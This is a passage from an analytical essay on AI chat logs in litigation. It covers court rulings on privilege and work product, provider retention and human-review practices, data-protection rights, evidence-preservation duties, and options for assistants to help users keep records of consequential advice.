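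She thought assistants had a stronger case than email, because companies design them to invite candid disclosure and they simulate empathy. This explains why users feel that a conversation is private, but it doesn't answer the point about the written policy. Rakoff relied on the specific rights Anthropic had reserved as well as on the presence of a third party. But many online services reserve similar rights, and if such clauses always destroyed confidentiality, much ordinary correspondence between lawyers and clients would be at risk. A later court could reach the same result as *Heppner* simply because Claude is not a lawyer.

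### Rulings that protected the user

On the day of the ruling against Heppner, a federal magistrate judge in Michigan reached the opposite result on work product. Sohyon Warner was suing her former employer, Gilbarco, and representing herself after her lawyers withdrew. The company asked for everything concerning her use of AI tools in the lawsuit. Anthony Patti (2026) denied the request in *Warner v. Gilbarco, Inc*.

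A party loses attorney-client privilege by sharing the material with almost any outsider, and Gilbarco argued that Warner had likewise given up work-product protection by using ChatGPT. Patti replied that a party loses that protection only by disclosing the material to an adversary or in a way likely to get it to one. He added that ChatGPT and similar programs are "tools, not persons".

The ruling is narrower than it first appears because Patti gave several independent reasons for refusing Gilbarco's request. The first was that Gilbarco filed it 18 days after the discovery deadline. He also thought the chats were irrelevant, or at most marginally relevant, so Gilbarco would have lost even if Patti had never considered work product.

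In the Colorado case, Archie Morgan was also suing a former employer without a lawyer. Dominguez Braswell held that his work with an assistant could qualify for protection, but ordered him to name any AI tool he had used with the company's confidential documents. He had not shown how the name alone would reveal his strategy, and the company needed it to find out where its documents had gone. She also barred him from putting such documents into consumer versions of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini.

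In *Assini v. Hayward*, Alpha Tech Lending, its founder and others sued the company's former president, John Recchio, over a competing business. Recchio was representing himself, and the plaintiffs subpoenaed the AI provider, OpenAI, for the prompts, uploads and answers behind his court filings, and for any chats that mentioned them, the company or the claims. Rhonda Fischer (2026) quashed the subpoena, so OpenAI did not have to comply.

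Fischer, a New York state judge, adopted the Colorado court's reasoning and noted its view that *Heppner* was different because it was a criminal case. New York protects material only if its owner prepared it solely for litigation, and an opponent can overcome that protection by showing a substantial need for the material. Fischer did not separately consider whether some of the chats that mentioned the company were ordinary business questions. She also warned Recchio that his use of AI was making the case harder to manage and directed him to follow the state courts' rules on AI use. The plaintiffs said they intended to appeal, according to The Law Reporters' *Judge Blocks Bid to Access ChatGPT Records* (2026).

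The decision rested on the purpose of the chats, and Fischer did not discuss the Stored Communications Act. If the Act covers assistants, a civil subpoena for the contents of chats should fail whatever their purpose. The question has come up again in a criminal case. *Former Goldman Sachs Casino Fraudster Moves to Quash OpenAI Subpoena Citing Privilege* (Lee, 2026) reported in June that Richard Kim, the former head of Zero Edge Corporation, was fighting a subpoena to OpenAI in his fraud prosecution. No ruling on his request has been reported.

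### Which facts separate the cases

One partial explanation for the different results is that Warner, Morgan and Recchio were acting as their own lawyers, so their thinking about the case was also their lawyer's thinking, while Heppner had lawyers and worked apart from them. This does not account for *Tate Group Automotive v. Legacy Automotive Capital*, a Texas ruling from the day before *Assini*. In that case, a principal of the company that was suing had used ChatGPT. The principal was not a lawyer, and the company had lawyers.

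Judge Grant Dorfman read the chats privately and protected most of them. According to Foley & Lardner's *Texas Business Court Weighs In on Discoverability of AI Prompts* (2026), he expressly rejected the reasoning in *Heppner*. Spencer Fane's *Courts Begin Shielding AI Prompts and Outputs From Discovery* (2026) describes a milder disagreement, saying he found *Heppner* irrelevant because a Texas rule governed. That rule covers material that either a party or its lawyer prepares in anticipation of litigation. Dorfman still ordered the company to hand over pages that did not qualify for protection, along with the discovery documents it had shared with ChatGPT.

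Courts disagree mainly about whose preparation the law protects. A court that protects the lawyer's thinking will ask whether a lawyer directed the work, while a court that protects the party's own preparation will ask whether the party was preparing for a lawsuit.

| Case | Who used the assistant | How the other side sought the material | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Heppner*, federal court in New York, February 2026 | A criminal defendant with lawyers, on his own initiative | The FBI seized it under a search warrant | No protection |
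| *Warner*, federal court in Michigan, February 2026 | A civil plaintiff without a lawyer | A demand to her | Protected |
| *Morgan*, federal court in Colorado, March 2026 | A civil plaintiff without a lawyer | A demand for the tool's name | Protection available, but he had to name the tool |
| *Tate Group*, Texas state court, June 2026 | A principal of a company with lawyers | A demand to the company | Mostly protected |
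| *Assini*, New York state court, June 2026 | A civil defendant without a lawyer | A subpoena to OpenAI | Subpoena quashed |
| *Conservation Law Foundation v. Equilon*, federal court in Connecticut, November 2026 | An expert witness's research assistant | A demand to the party that hired the expert | Prompts must be disclosed |

In the Connecticut case, an environmental group was suing over a fuel terminal in New Haven. Its expert, the historian Naomi Oreskes, had a research assistant who used OpenAI's GPT-4o to pick out the documents she would review. Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) explains that experts have to disclose the basis for their opinions, and that Judge Vernon Oliver treated the prompts as part of that basis. The group has until 18 December 2026 to comply, but its team did not keep a complete record of the prompts. The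 ruling does not conflict with the cases that protected private preparation, because Oreskes was offering her conclusions as evidence.

Several questions remain open. Rakoff suggested that if Heppner's lawyers had told him to use Claude, it might have counted as their agent, much like an accountant whom a lawyer brings in to help. *In initial rulings, US federal courts split* (Schwinger, 2026) notes that neither *Heppner* nor *Warner* dealt with a company's private assistant whose terms forbid training and disclosure to others. Such terms would weaken the finding that the exchanges were not confidential, but the assistant would still not be a lawyer.

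### Ordinary advice has the least protection

All the users who won protection were already involved in lawsuits. Work product does not cover a question about a medicine, a pension or a hotel refund asked before any dispute is expected. According to The Employer Handbook's *The Civil Case That Brings Some Sanity to the AI Privilege Debate*, the protection applies only if a lawsuit is a realistic prospect. An employee who uses ChatGPT to write a complaint to HR while still in the job isn't necessarily preparing to sue. If she later sues, the complaint itself is open to discovery, but it is less certain whether the prompts behind it are.

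The note that the traveller wrote at 20:40 on 2 March would not qualify as work product, because there was no dispute yet. If the traveller asks an assistant on 13 March how to sue the hotel, that conversation has a better claim to protection. Spencer Fane recommends keeping litigation chats separate from other chats. This would let the traveller hand over the original conversation about the refund without having to pick out the parts where they discussed the weaknesses of their case.

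### What logs have proved

The most detailed ruling to draw on a chatbot's advice is about a business plan. In 2021 the South Korean games company Krafton bought Unknown Worlds, the studio that made *Subnautica*, for $500 million and promised up to $250 million more if the studio earned enough. The contract left three executives in control of the studio and let Krafton dismiss them only for serious misconduct. In May 2025 Krafton's finance team projected that the next game would trigger a further payment of $191.8 million. Changhan Kim, Krafton's chief executive, thought the contract was a bad deal and feared being seen as a "pushover".

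On 2 June a colleague warned Kim that dismissing the executives would probably not cancel the payment. He consulted ChatGPT, then complained to her that it also answered that the payment would be difficult to cancel. At ChatGPT's suggestion he set up an internal task force. ChatGPT also wrote him a plan in case the two sides could not agree on a deal. The plan included taking control of the studio's publishing rights on Steam, an online games shop, and telling the public that Krafton was protecting quality. In *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc* (2026), a Delaware judge, Vice Chancellor Will, found that Krafton followed most of the plan over the next month.

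On 1 July Krafton dismissed the three executives. Its only stated reason was that they meant to release the game too early. During the lawsuit it switched to other reasons, which Will held were pretexts. She ordered Krafton to give Ted Gill, the studio's chief executive, his job and authority back, and extended the period for earning the extra payment.

The ChatGPT material helped show that Kim was looking for a way out of the payment before Krafton announced its concern about quality. The case would have been strong without it. On 27 June, for example, a colleague wrote to him that "it might actually be easier to just do a takeover", and he replied, "Set a date." But the plan made it unusually easy to compare what Krafton intended with what it did.

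Kim admitted at trial that he had deleted relevant ChatGPT logs, including the one about cancelling the payment. The judge still knew roughly what ChatGPT had told Kim, because Kim had repeated it in a message to his colleague. He had also forwarded the plan, which recommended logging all communications.

A Michigan tyre salesman got into trouble over deletion. His former employer sued him, alleging that he had approached its customers after joining a rival, and he denied having signed a non-compete agreement. After months of discovery, his lawyer volunteered a full search of his devices to show that he had nothing to hide. The employer found that, after the lawsuit began, he had asked ChatGPT whether Yahoo could recover an email he had deleted a year earlier, and whether it could do so under a court-ordered subpoena.

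The employer argued that the chat undermined his denial and showed that he had tampered with evidence. In August 2026, according to Waldvogel and De Vynck, the judge called his conduct "compelling evidence" that he had intentionally withheld information. She ordered him to pay some of the employer's legal fees but let the case continue. The chat shows that he had deleted an email and was worried that someone might recover it, but not what the email said. This was still damaging because, as a litigant, he had a duty to preserve evidence.

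Other logs are easier to misread. R.K.C. told ChatGPT that his father expected a million-dollar settlement and had asked what would make him happy if the money did not. R.K.C. wanted to know what his father meant. A defence lawyer could present this as a sign that money was driving the case, but R.K.C. could equally have been a boy puzzled by his father's remark. His lawyers settled with three of the companies and dropped the claim against Meta, and one of them said the logs did not affect the outcome.

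Price told the Post that with a chatbot there is "no guessing at what your thought process is". This is true of some conversations, such as Schaefer's, but people also ask assistants about things they fear, things they have read and things that happened to a friend. A question may show that someone was thinking about a subject but not that they had done anything, so a court still needs to compare the log with other evidence.

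### When a log helps its owner

Jake Moffatt's screenshot of Air Canada's chatbot is still the clearest published example of a chat record helping the person who kept it. Winters's lawyers based his complaint against OpenAI on his conversations, but no court has ruled on it. Helpful logs may be more common than these cases suggest, because a company that sees its chatbot's mistake in writing has a reason to pay before anyone sues.

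American evidence law also makes a log easier to use against its owner than for them. An opponent can generally use a party's own statements as evidence that they are true. If the party offers the same statements for that purpose, they are hearsay, and the judge will exclude them unless an exception applies. The hotel could therefore quote the traveller's message "I know I should check the terms first", but the traveller might not be able to use "my rate is flexible" to prove that it was, and would need the booking confirmation instead.

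The hearsay rule should not keep out the assistant's answer, because the traveller offers it only to show what they read. The exception for statements about a person's plans and state of mind at the time should cover a message such as "I'll cancel tonight, then". An advice record can therefore help prove reliance even when it cannot prove the facts that the user typed in.

Most reported rulings on whether private chat logs are protected come from the United States. Other legal systems may have different rules. English law, for instance, has a litigation privilege that can cover a client's confidential communications with third parties if their dominant purpose is a current or expected lawsuit. In England, someone in Heppner's position would probably not need to show that a lawyer had directed the work, but would still have to argue that a conversation with an assistant is confidential.

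### Should there be a privilege for AI conversations?

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has argued that conversations with AI should have the same protection as conversations with a doctor or lawyer, because people increasingly take the same sensitive questions to assistants. Such protection would go further than the rulings on work product, because it would cover people who were not preparing for a lawsuit and would apply no matter where the other side obtained the log.

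American federal courts do not recognise a general doctor-patient privilege, although most states do, so the comparison with doctors is weaker in federal court than it sounds. Federal judges can create new privileges, and the Supreme Court recognised one for psychotherapists in 1996. It reasoned that treatment depends on patients speaking frankly, and that they would hold back if a court could make the therapist repeat what they said. People already confide in assistants without that protection, so it is harder to argue that they need a privilege to speak frankly. This could change if more lawyers warn their clients against doing so.

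Robbins objects that a program has no professional duties. A lawyer who betrays a client can lose their licence, and the privilege is part of a system that holds lawyers to account. Laura Abelson, a law professor at Southern Methodist University, told the Post that courts are very unlikely to recognise a privilege while the field is unregulated. Lawmakers could possibly grant a privilege only to services that accept duties of confidentiality and care in return. Providers of general assistants have so far insisted that they do not give professional advice, which makes it awkward for them to ask for a professional's protection.

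A privilege would also keep useful evidence out of court. A client can tell a lawyer about a past crime in confidence, so a privilege modelled on lawyer-client privilege would have covered Schaefer's messages about the cars. It would probably not have covered Zhou's threats, because lawyer-client privilege does not protect plans for a future crime. It would also be difficult to define which subjects the privilege covers. People see a lawyer about legal problems, but a single conversation with an assistant can move from a recipe to a divorce.

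Lawmakers could instead tighten the rules for getting logs from providers, for example by stating that the Stored Communications Act covers assistants. That would be simpler and would still let courts use properly obtained logs. But it would not have helped Heppner or Schaefer, because investigators found Heppner's conversations on property they had seized and Schaefer's on a phone he had agreed to let them search.

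Users who want to rely on their own records would need to be able to waive any new privilege. Courts generally do not let a party reveal the favourable part of a privileged conversation and withhold the rest on the same subject. The traveller could produce the answer about the 14 days, but would then also have to produce the advice to check the booking confirmation.

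## How long to keep a record and who should hold it

Courts give ordinary advice conversations little protection, so what an opponent can find depends largely on which copies still exist. Those copies also limit what the user can prove. The provider decides how long to keep the copy on its servers, and the user has only partial control over that.

### What the providers keep

The retention periods in the table are for personal accounts and come from OpenAI, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*. Employer and school accounts may follow different rules.

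| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved chats | Until the user deletes them | No fixed limit; the user can delete them | 18 months by default; the user can choose 3 months, 36 months or no limit |
| Deleted chats | Up to 30 days on OpenAI's systems | Up to 30 days on Anthropic's systems | Up to three years if a human reviewer has read them |
| Temporary chats | Up to 30 days | Anthropic calls these incognito chats and does not train on them | 72 hours |

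Each company makes exceptions, which usually lengthen the period. If Anthropic's automated systems flag a chat as breaking its usage policy, the company keeps the text for up to two years and the chat's safety scores for up to seven. OpenAI keeps deleted chats longer if security or the law requires it, and its 30-day deletion promise does not cover copies that it has already separated from the user's account. Deleting a ChatGPT conversation does not delete files saved separately to the user's Library, so someone who uploaded a blood test may have to delete that file too.

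Feedback can create another copy of a conversation. Anthropic keeps data connected with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating for five years. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, either button lets the company train on the entire conversation, even if the user has opted out of training. A user who reports dangerous advice this way may leave the provider with a lasting copy without having one themselves.

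Consent to training affects retention most at Anthropic, which may keep de-identified chats for up to five years if the user allows training. Anthropic's *Updates to our consumer terms* (2025) gave existing users until 8 October 2025 to decide, after which they had to choose before they could keep using Claude. The longer period applies to new and resumed chats, so reopening an old conversation about a divorce to ask one more question brings it under the five-year rule. Deleting a chat keeps it out of future training, but not out of training already under way. OpenAI trains on personal chats unless the user opts out, and the opt-out covers only new conversations.

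Google uses one Gemini setting, "Keep Activity," to control both training and chat history. When it is off, Google does not train on new chats unless the user sends feedback, but it also keeps them for only 72 hours. A user who wants a record but does not want to contribute to training therefore has three days to copy each conversation.

The copies that companies keep for years are little help to someone who needs evidence. Google disconnects reviewed chats from the user's account and Anthropic de-identifies its training data, so neither company could easily find one person's conversation in those copies.

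### The New York Times order

In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", overriding the company's promise to delete users' chats. The New York Times and other publishers were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and thought that users' conversations might contain evidence, though most ChatGPT users had nothing to do with the lawsuit.

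According to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), the order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, along with developers who used the API without a zero-data-retention agreement. It did not cover the Enterprise and Edu plans, or API customers with such an agreement, whose messages OpenAI never stores. OpenAI therefore had to keep the chats of a person asking about a diagnosis at home, but could still delete a large company's chats on schedule.

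OpenAI called the demand an overreach and appealed. It kept the data in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could open. Its duty to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025, and Wang's order of 9 October confirmed the change. According to Willison (2025), in *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data*, the publishers could still access the logs OpenAI had already saved, and OpenAI also had to keep data from accounts that the Times had flagged.

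In an update dated 22 October, OpenAI described what remained as limited user data from April to September 2025. The range probably starts in April because chats that users deleted late that month were still within the 30-day period when the order arrived. OpenAI no longer had to keep conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. Suppose a woman in Ohio and a man in France each deleted a chat about their health on 1 June 2025. Both would have expected it to be erased by the start of July. The man's chat should have been erased after the order ended, but a copy of the woman's may still exist, and OpenAI gave no date for destroying it.

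Later in 2025, the court ordered OpenAI to give the publishers about 20 million conversations, with identifying details removed. OpenAI had offered to search for conversations that mentioned the publishers' work, but the court wanted the whole sample. Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order. According to Tyson & Mendes' *From Novelty to Evidence*, a law firm's guide for litigators, he thought four safeguards were enough to protect users:

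- OpenAI would remove identifying details.
- A protective order would restrict how the publishers used the logs.
- Only the publishers' lawyers could read them.
- The sample was small compared with the tens of billions of logs that OpenAI held, which makes it 0.2% of them at most.

Stein also thought people have a weaker claim to privacy in messages they chose to send to an AI company than in telephone calls the government has wiretapped. McGrath North (2026), another law firm, points out that protective orders may give less protection once a case reaches trial. A commentator quoted in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* warned against over-dramatising the order, since the publishers wanted the logs for analysis and had no plan to publish them. That is fair, but removing a name does not anonymise a conversation in which someone describes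 their employer, town and illness.

The preservation order affected users who had deleted their chats, while the 20 million logs covered by the other order came, by McGrath North's account, from conversations that OpenAI kept in the ordinary course of business. The preservation order did not help users who had deleted something by mistake and needed it back, because OpenAI could use the locked copies only to meet legal obligations. A court can override a company's promise to delete chats, but users cannot count on a court having saved a conversation they need.

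### Other ways that chats get out

Many users have exposed their own conversations by sharing them. In 2025, a researcher collected almost 100,000 shared ChatGPT conversations that anyone could find through Google, according to 404 Media's *Nearly 100,000 ChatGPT Conversations Were Searchable on Google*. Users had ticked a box that made a shared chat visible to search engines. OpenAI, which did not dispute the figure, removed the option and called it a short-lived experiment.

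Removing the option did not remove copies held elsewhere. 404 Media's *More than 130,000 Claude, Grok, ChatGPT, and Other LLM Chats Readable* describes another collection on the Internet Archive, which runs the Wayback Machine.

Software faults have exposed chats too. The Decoder reported that OpenAI took ChatGPT offline in March 2023 after a bug showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. *Oddest ChatGPT leaks yet* describes prompts that turned up in Google Search Console, a tool that shows website owners which searches led to their pages. An analyst named Packer traced them to a faulty version of the prompt box that made ChatGPT search the web almost every time. He alleged that OpenAI was sending Google any prompt that required a Google search.

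In May 2026, a San Diego woman sued OpenAI, alleging that tracking code on ChatGPT's website sent users' questions and personal identifiers to Meta and Google, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT sued over secret data transfers to Meta and Google* (2026). The allegation remains unproved, and OpenAI says it does not share ChatGPT conversations with advertisers.

Human review exposes users' conversations even when everything is working as intended. Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, based on leaked documents, that OpenAI uses hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations, some of them complete, and rate the replies. The contractors do not see usernames, but Constantin (2026) reported in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* that they can see a summary of the user's memories, which sometimes shows what the person has used ChatGPT for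 and where they may live.

OpenAI first runs the text through a program called Privacy Filter, which it admits can miss uncommon identifiers and remove too little when it has little context. Advice conversations often contain these identifiers, such as a rare diagnosis or the name of a small employer. In a survey of 300 American ChatGPT users by Tran, Lu and colleagues, 82% rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, above email and social media posts. Nearly half had discussed their health with a chatbot, and over a third had discussed their personal finances.

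On 16 September 2026, two days after Cox's report, two users filed a proposed class action against OpenAI. They allege that it misled them about privacy and that "strangers" at outside companies review millions of conversations without consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. No ruling has been reported. The case may depend on how clearly OpenAI told its users about the practice. OpenAI did not answer when Cox asked where it had told them, and pointed to a help page only after the report came out.

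OpenAI now lists four reasons why authorised staff and contractors may read a chat: investigating abuse or a security incident, giving support, handling legal matters, and improving its models. Opting out of training removes only the last reason. Anthropic told reporters that it uses human review for people who have turned on the training setting. Google's reviewers may still read chats for safety reasons when "Keep Activity" is off.

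### What data protection law gives the user

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the UK has kept in a similar form, gives people several rights over the provider's copy.

A user can ask a company for a copy of their personal data, usually for free, and the company normally has a month to reply. The reply should also say who has received the data and how long the company expects to keep it. The copy can include more than an ordinary export. OpenAI's *EU privacy policy* lists the date and time of each request, the internet address, the type of device and the country among the information the company collects. If OpenAI still holds those details, they could help a user show when a conversation took place and that it came from their own phone. The right covers personal data, not documents as such. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that people can demand whole documents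 only where they need them to understand the data, so a company might argue that it need not supply every general answer.

Users can ask for a portable copy of the data they provided, in a format that another program can read. This clearly covers their questions and files, but it may not cover the assistant's answers, since the user did not provide them. The ordinary export normally includes all of these, so this right matters mainly when the export fails.

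**Erasure.** Users can ask a company to delete their data, but it can refuse if it needs the data for legal claims.

Europeans also have a less familiar right. If a company no longer needs a user's data but the user needs it for a legal claim, the user can ask the company to keep it and do almost nothing else with it. Someone who realises that an important Gemini chat is about to reach its 18-month limit could use this right, though copying the chat is quicker.

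The GDPR also forbids companies to keep identifying data longer than its purpose requires. It sets no fixed period, so each company has to justify its own. Truly anonymous data falls outside the law, so the companies' three-year and five-year periods are easier to defend if nobody can link the text back to its writer. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the Court of Justice held that a company's duty to inform people applies when it collects their data, and that courts must judge that duty from the company's point of view. Constantin points out that OpenAI would not be helped by showing that a contractor could not identify who wrote a prompt.

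The limit does not apply to people who keep their own conversations at home, because the GDPR exempts purely personal or household activity. The United States has no general federal law like the GDPR, but California and some other states give residents the right to get a copy of their data and have it deleted.

### Who should hold the record

A user can leave a record with the provider, keep it on their own device, or put it in an independent store, such as a cloud folder or an adviser's files.

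| Holder | Loss | Tampering | Legal demands | Breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | The user deletes the chat, it reaches its time limit, or the user loses the account | The user cannot easily alter it, but the provider could | Police can get a warrant; civil subpoenas for the contents usually fail | One fault can expose many users, and staff may read some chats |
| User's own device | The device breaks or gets lost | The user can edit the file, so an opponent can question it | A court can order the user to produce it, and police can seize the device | Theft, malware, or a relative who knows the passcode |
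| Independent store | The user forgets the password or the service closes | A dated copy helps to reveal later changes | A court can order the user to fetch it, and police can get a warrant | Depends on the service; encrypting the file first limits the harm |

A civil opponent can obtain a relevant record no matter who holds it, because the court can order the user to produce anything they control. Tyson & Mendes advise lawyers to ask about particular dates and topics, since a demand for someone's whole chat history will meet objections about privacy and burden. They also supply a prompt for the other party to type into their own chatbot, asking it to list every past conversation about the accident, the injuries or the lawsuit. Like any summary by an assistant, the list could be wrong, so a user who receives such a request would do better to offer the transcripts instead.

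A folder of old chats on a laptop is more exposed to a police search than to a civil claim, because officers may take the whole device, as they did in Bradley Heppner's case.

A record of an important conversation is safest with all three holders, because each makes up for weaknesses in the others. Users should therefore keep an important chat in their account even after they export it. They can delete other chats.

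### Five chats in a thousand

Suppose someone has 1,000 conversations with an assistant in a year, and five of them lead to decisions worth more than €500: buying a used car, repairing a roof, moving a pension, claiming a tax deduction and ending a lease. If the user keeps only those five, then at that rate a thief or an investigator would find 30 conversations after six years instead of 6,000.

The true figure is higher because deletion takes time. If the user deletes each unwanted chat on the day it ends and OpenAI takes the full 30 days to erase it, about 82 chats are waiting for deletion at any moment. The five chats the user keeps are also likely to be among the most revealing, since they concern the user's money and home. Counting chats therefore exaggerates the gain in privacy, but the user has still removed hundreds of conversations that could embarrass them and would never have helped.

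A threshold of €500 would also have discarded the traveller's hotel conversation, because the booking cost €480, and probably the bromide patient's questions about salt. A better rule is to keep any conversation that led to a decision about health, work or legal rights, and any that involved money the user would try to recover. If that adds seven chats a year, the share rises to 1.2%.

A harder problem is that people often learn too late which conversation mattered. The hotel refused the traveller's refund ten days after the advice, but the man with bromide poisoning took sodium bromide for three months before he reached hospital. Waiting three months before sorting chats would catch many such problems, but it would leave about 250 unsorted chats in the account, plus those awaiting deletion.

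Some harms build up over many conversations. If Scott Winters had kept only the few chats that seemed important at the time, he would have lost the evidence for his lawyers' claim that the warnings dwindled. Someone who asks an assistant about a continuing illness or dispute should keep all the chats about it, including those that seem unimportant.

### How long a claim stays open

A record is useful as evidence for as long as someone can still bring a claim. The limits vary by country and by type of claim, and these are some common ones:

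| Claim | Usual time limit |
|---|---|
| Breach of contract or careless advice, England and Wales | Six years |
| Personal injury, England and Wales | Three years from the injury, or from learning of it |
| Most contract claims, Germany | Three years from the end of the year in which the claim arose and the claimant knew of it |
| Personal injury, California | Two years |
| Injury under the EU's new Product Liability Directive | Three years from learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible, and generally no more than ten years after the product went on the market |

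Many exceptions apply, such as those for children and for losses that nobody could have noticed at first, so anyone close to a limit should ask a lawyer.

If German law governs the traveller's refund claim, which arose in March 2026, the three-year limit runs from the end of 2026 to the end of 2029. Google's default setting would delete a Gemini chat from 2 March 2026 in early September 2027, more than two years too soon, and even the 36-month setting would delete it in March 2029. Of Google's four options, only the one with no time limit would cover the whole period, but it would also keep every other chat in the account. Most people would do better to copy the one conversation and leave the setting alone.

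The period should run from the time when the harm could appear. Advice about a roof proves good or bad within a few winters, but advice about moving a pension may not do so until retirement. English law allows for this delay in negligence claims by giving people three years from when they could first have known of a hidden loss, up to 15 years after the careless act. Adding a few months at the end is also wise, because a claimant in England can start a case on the last permitted day and normally has four more months to deliver the papers to the defendant. A user who is being sued would need their records then.

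Once the period is over, the user has little reason to keep the record. Putting the deletion date in the file name, such as "hotel refund, delete after June 2030", saves the user from working it out again.

### When deleting has to stop

Users are generally free to delete their own chats, including embarrassing ones, until they are involved in a lawsuit or can reasonably expect one. From then on, the preservation duty means they must keep whatever is relevant, whether it helps them or not. The law draws the line there because a person who expects a dispute can tell which records will hurt their case and could win by destroying them.

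Suppose the traveller deletes old chats on the fifth of every month. On 5 March 2026 they delete a February conversation in which the assistant explained that flexible rates often require guests to request a refund when they cancel. They have no dispute with the hotel, so they have done nothing wrong. Suppose instead that the hotel refuses the refund on 12 March, the traveller asks an assistant how to sue on 13 March, and they delete the February conversation on 5 April. They are following the same routine, but they have now destroyed evidence that they knew the rule.

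In American federal courts, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure applies when a party loses electronic records it should have kept, because it failed to take reasonable steps to keep them, and the records cannot be restored or replaced. If the loss harms the other side, the judge can order whatever is needed to repair that harm. The harshest penalties, such as telling the jury to assume that the records were unfavourable or deciding the case against the party, require a finding that the party meant to deprive the other side of the evidence. A deletion routine that began long before the dispute makes that intent harder to prove, but it does not excuse someone who let the routine continue.

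English rules for larger cases require lawyers to tell clients to preserve documents as soon as they contemplate litigation, including documents they would otherwise routinely delete. German courts do not have American-style discovery, but they can hold the destruction of evidence against the party responsible.

The duty covers relevant records, so the traveller could go on deleting recipes. But sorting chats during a dispute is risky, because the other side may later argue about every choice. It is simpler to do the following on the day the dispute becomes likely:

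1. Stop deleting, and change any automatic limit, such as Gemini's, to the longest available.
2. Request a full export from every assistant account that might contain something relevant.
3. Keep old phones and laptops that hold copies, and do not edit or retry messages in the relevant conversations.
4. Avoid temporary chats for anything connected with the dispute, since an opponent could argue that the user chose them so that the messages would disappear.

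Someone who has deleted a relevant chat should act quickly, because the company may still have it. OpenAI, for instance, may hold the data for up to 30 days. A European can send an access request and ask the company to keep the data, and an American's lawyer can write to the company asking it to preserve the conversation. The company may not find the chat in time, but the attempt is evidence that the user did not mean to hide it.

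If the dispute is with the provider, the provider has the same duty. A provider with a billion users cannot easily know that one of them is about to sue, so the user should tell it in writing, naming the account, the dates of the conversations and the harm. A provider that lets the server copy or its internal logs disappear after receiving that letter will have difficulty explaining the loss to a judge.

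## What an assistant should offer, and when

Users now do nearly all the work of keeping a record. They have to recognise that a conversation matters, copy it, save its sources and remember to delete it later. Assistants could take over some of this work, and providers have four broad options: leave it to the user, make export easy and complete, offer to save a record when the advice is consequential, or record every conversation automatically. Most providers are somewhere between the first two, and no major provider appears to offer a record just as someone is about to act on advice.

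The right policy depends on who is asking. These three users are invented:

- The traveller, on 2 March, has the assistant's answer about the refund and has not yet cancelled the €480 booking.
- A bookkeeper in Texas learns that the police are looking into payments from her employer's account. She asks an assistant whether paying the money back would end the matter.
- A woman in a US state that bans most abortions is bleeding early in a pregnancy. She asks whether she can wait until morning to see a doctor. She shares a tablet with her partner, who does not know that she is pregnant.

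### Four policies and three users

| Policy | The traveller | The bookkeeper | The pregnant woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it to the user | Has a record only if they think of making one | Gets no extra copy | Gets no extra copy, and may have nothing to show a doctor |
| Easy, complete export | Can get the full record after the hotel refuses | Can give her lawyer the exact words, but so can anyone who searches her phone | Can show a doctor the exact advice, but her partner could export it too |
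| Offer when the advice is consequential | Gets a prompt to check and save before cancelling | Gains an extra copy of a damaging question if she accepts | May find the offer useful or alarming |
| Automatic recording | Has a record without any effort | Has an extra copy that she never asked for | Has to find and delete the record before her partner sees it |

Leaving record-keeping to the user protects the two women less than it seems to, because police with a warrant could already get their saved chats.

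Easy export would let the traveller wait until something went wrong before saving a record. On 12 March they could press one button and get the whole conversation, with the time of each message, the model's name and any repeated answers. But the hotel changed its page on 9 March, so the file would be much less useful without the text the assistant read on 2 March. The provider would have to store that text with the conversation.

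An offer would reach the traveller before they cancelled, when it could still prevent the loss. Offering is also the easiest policy to get wrong, because the assistant has to judge from a few messages whether a record would help or hurt the person.

Automatic recording would suit people who never think about records, but its drawbacks would be too great for everyone else. Someone with 1,000 conversations a year might have 12 worth keeping, and the other 988 records could only put them at risk of exposure. The bookkeeper also could not safely delete a file that the assistant had made without asking her, because American law makes it a crime to destroy records in order to obstruct an investigation.

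The best approach is to let everyone easily export the advice they get and occasionally offer to help them keep a record. The arguments about records mostly affect how often an assistant should offer and what it should tell people first.

### Redress, correction and the comparison with human advisers

Records help people get their money back and help companies find mistakes. Jake Moffatt's screenshot helped him get money back from Air Canada and alerted the airline to its chatbot's mistake. Any correction could also help customers who had kept no records.

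Few people will sue over €480, and those who do will need much more than a transcript, but a record is often most useful before any claim. A doctor who reads the pregnant woman's conversation can see that she waited because the assistant told her to, and what she had told it about the bleeding. No published study counts how often saved conversations lead to a refund or a correction, so nobody knows how large the benefit is.

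The comparison with human advisers also favours records, up to a point. Many advisers have to keep a file, and ACUS recommended written records even for tools whose operators disclaim reliance. But a lawyer's client also gets confidentiality and a duty of care, which the user of an assistant would not. This is a good reason not to force records on people, but assistants can still offer them, since users can decline.

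### Does keeping a record make people more careful?

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (a 2026 paper) describes appropriate reliance as being able to tell correct AI advice from incorrect advice, and acting on the difference. Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice. The paper focuses on how to measure both, but nobody appears to have measured them in people who keep records. A record could plausibly reduce or increase over-reliance. The traveller might check the hotel's page because someone may later read the file, or might skip the check because the file feels like insurance.

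The nearest evidence comes from older experiments in which people were told they would have to answer for their decisions. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had airline pilots fly simulated flights in which the automated systems sometimes failed. Making the pilots accountable did not significantly change their performance. Pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more, but they may have been more careful people to begin with.

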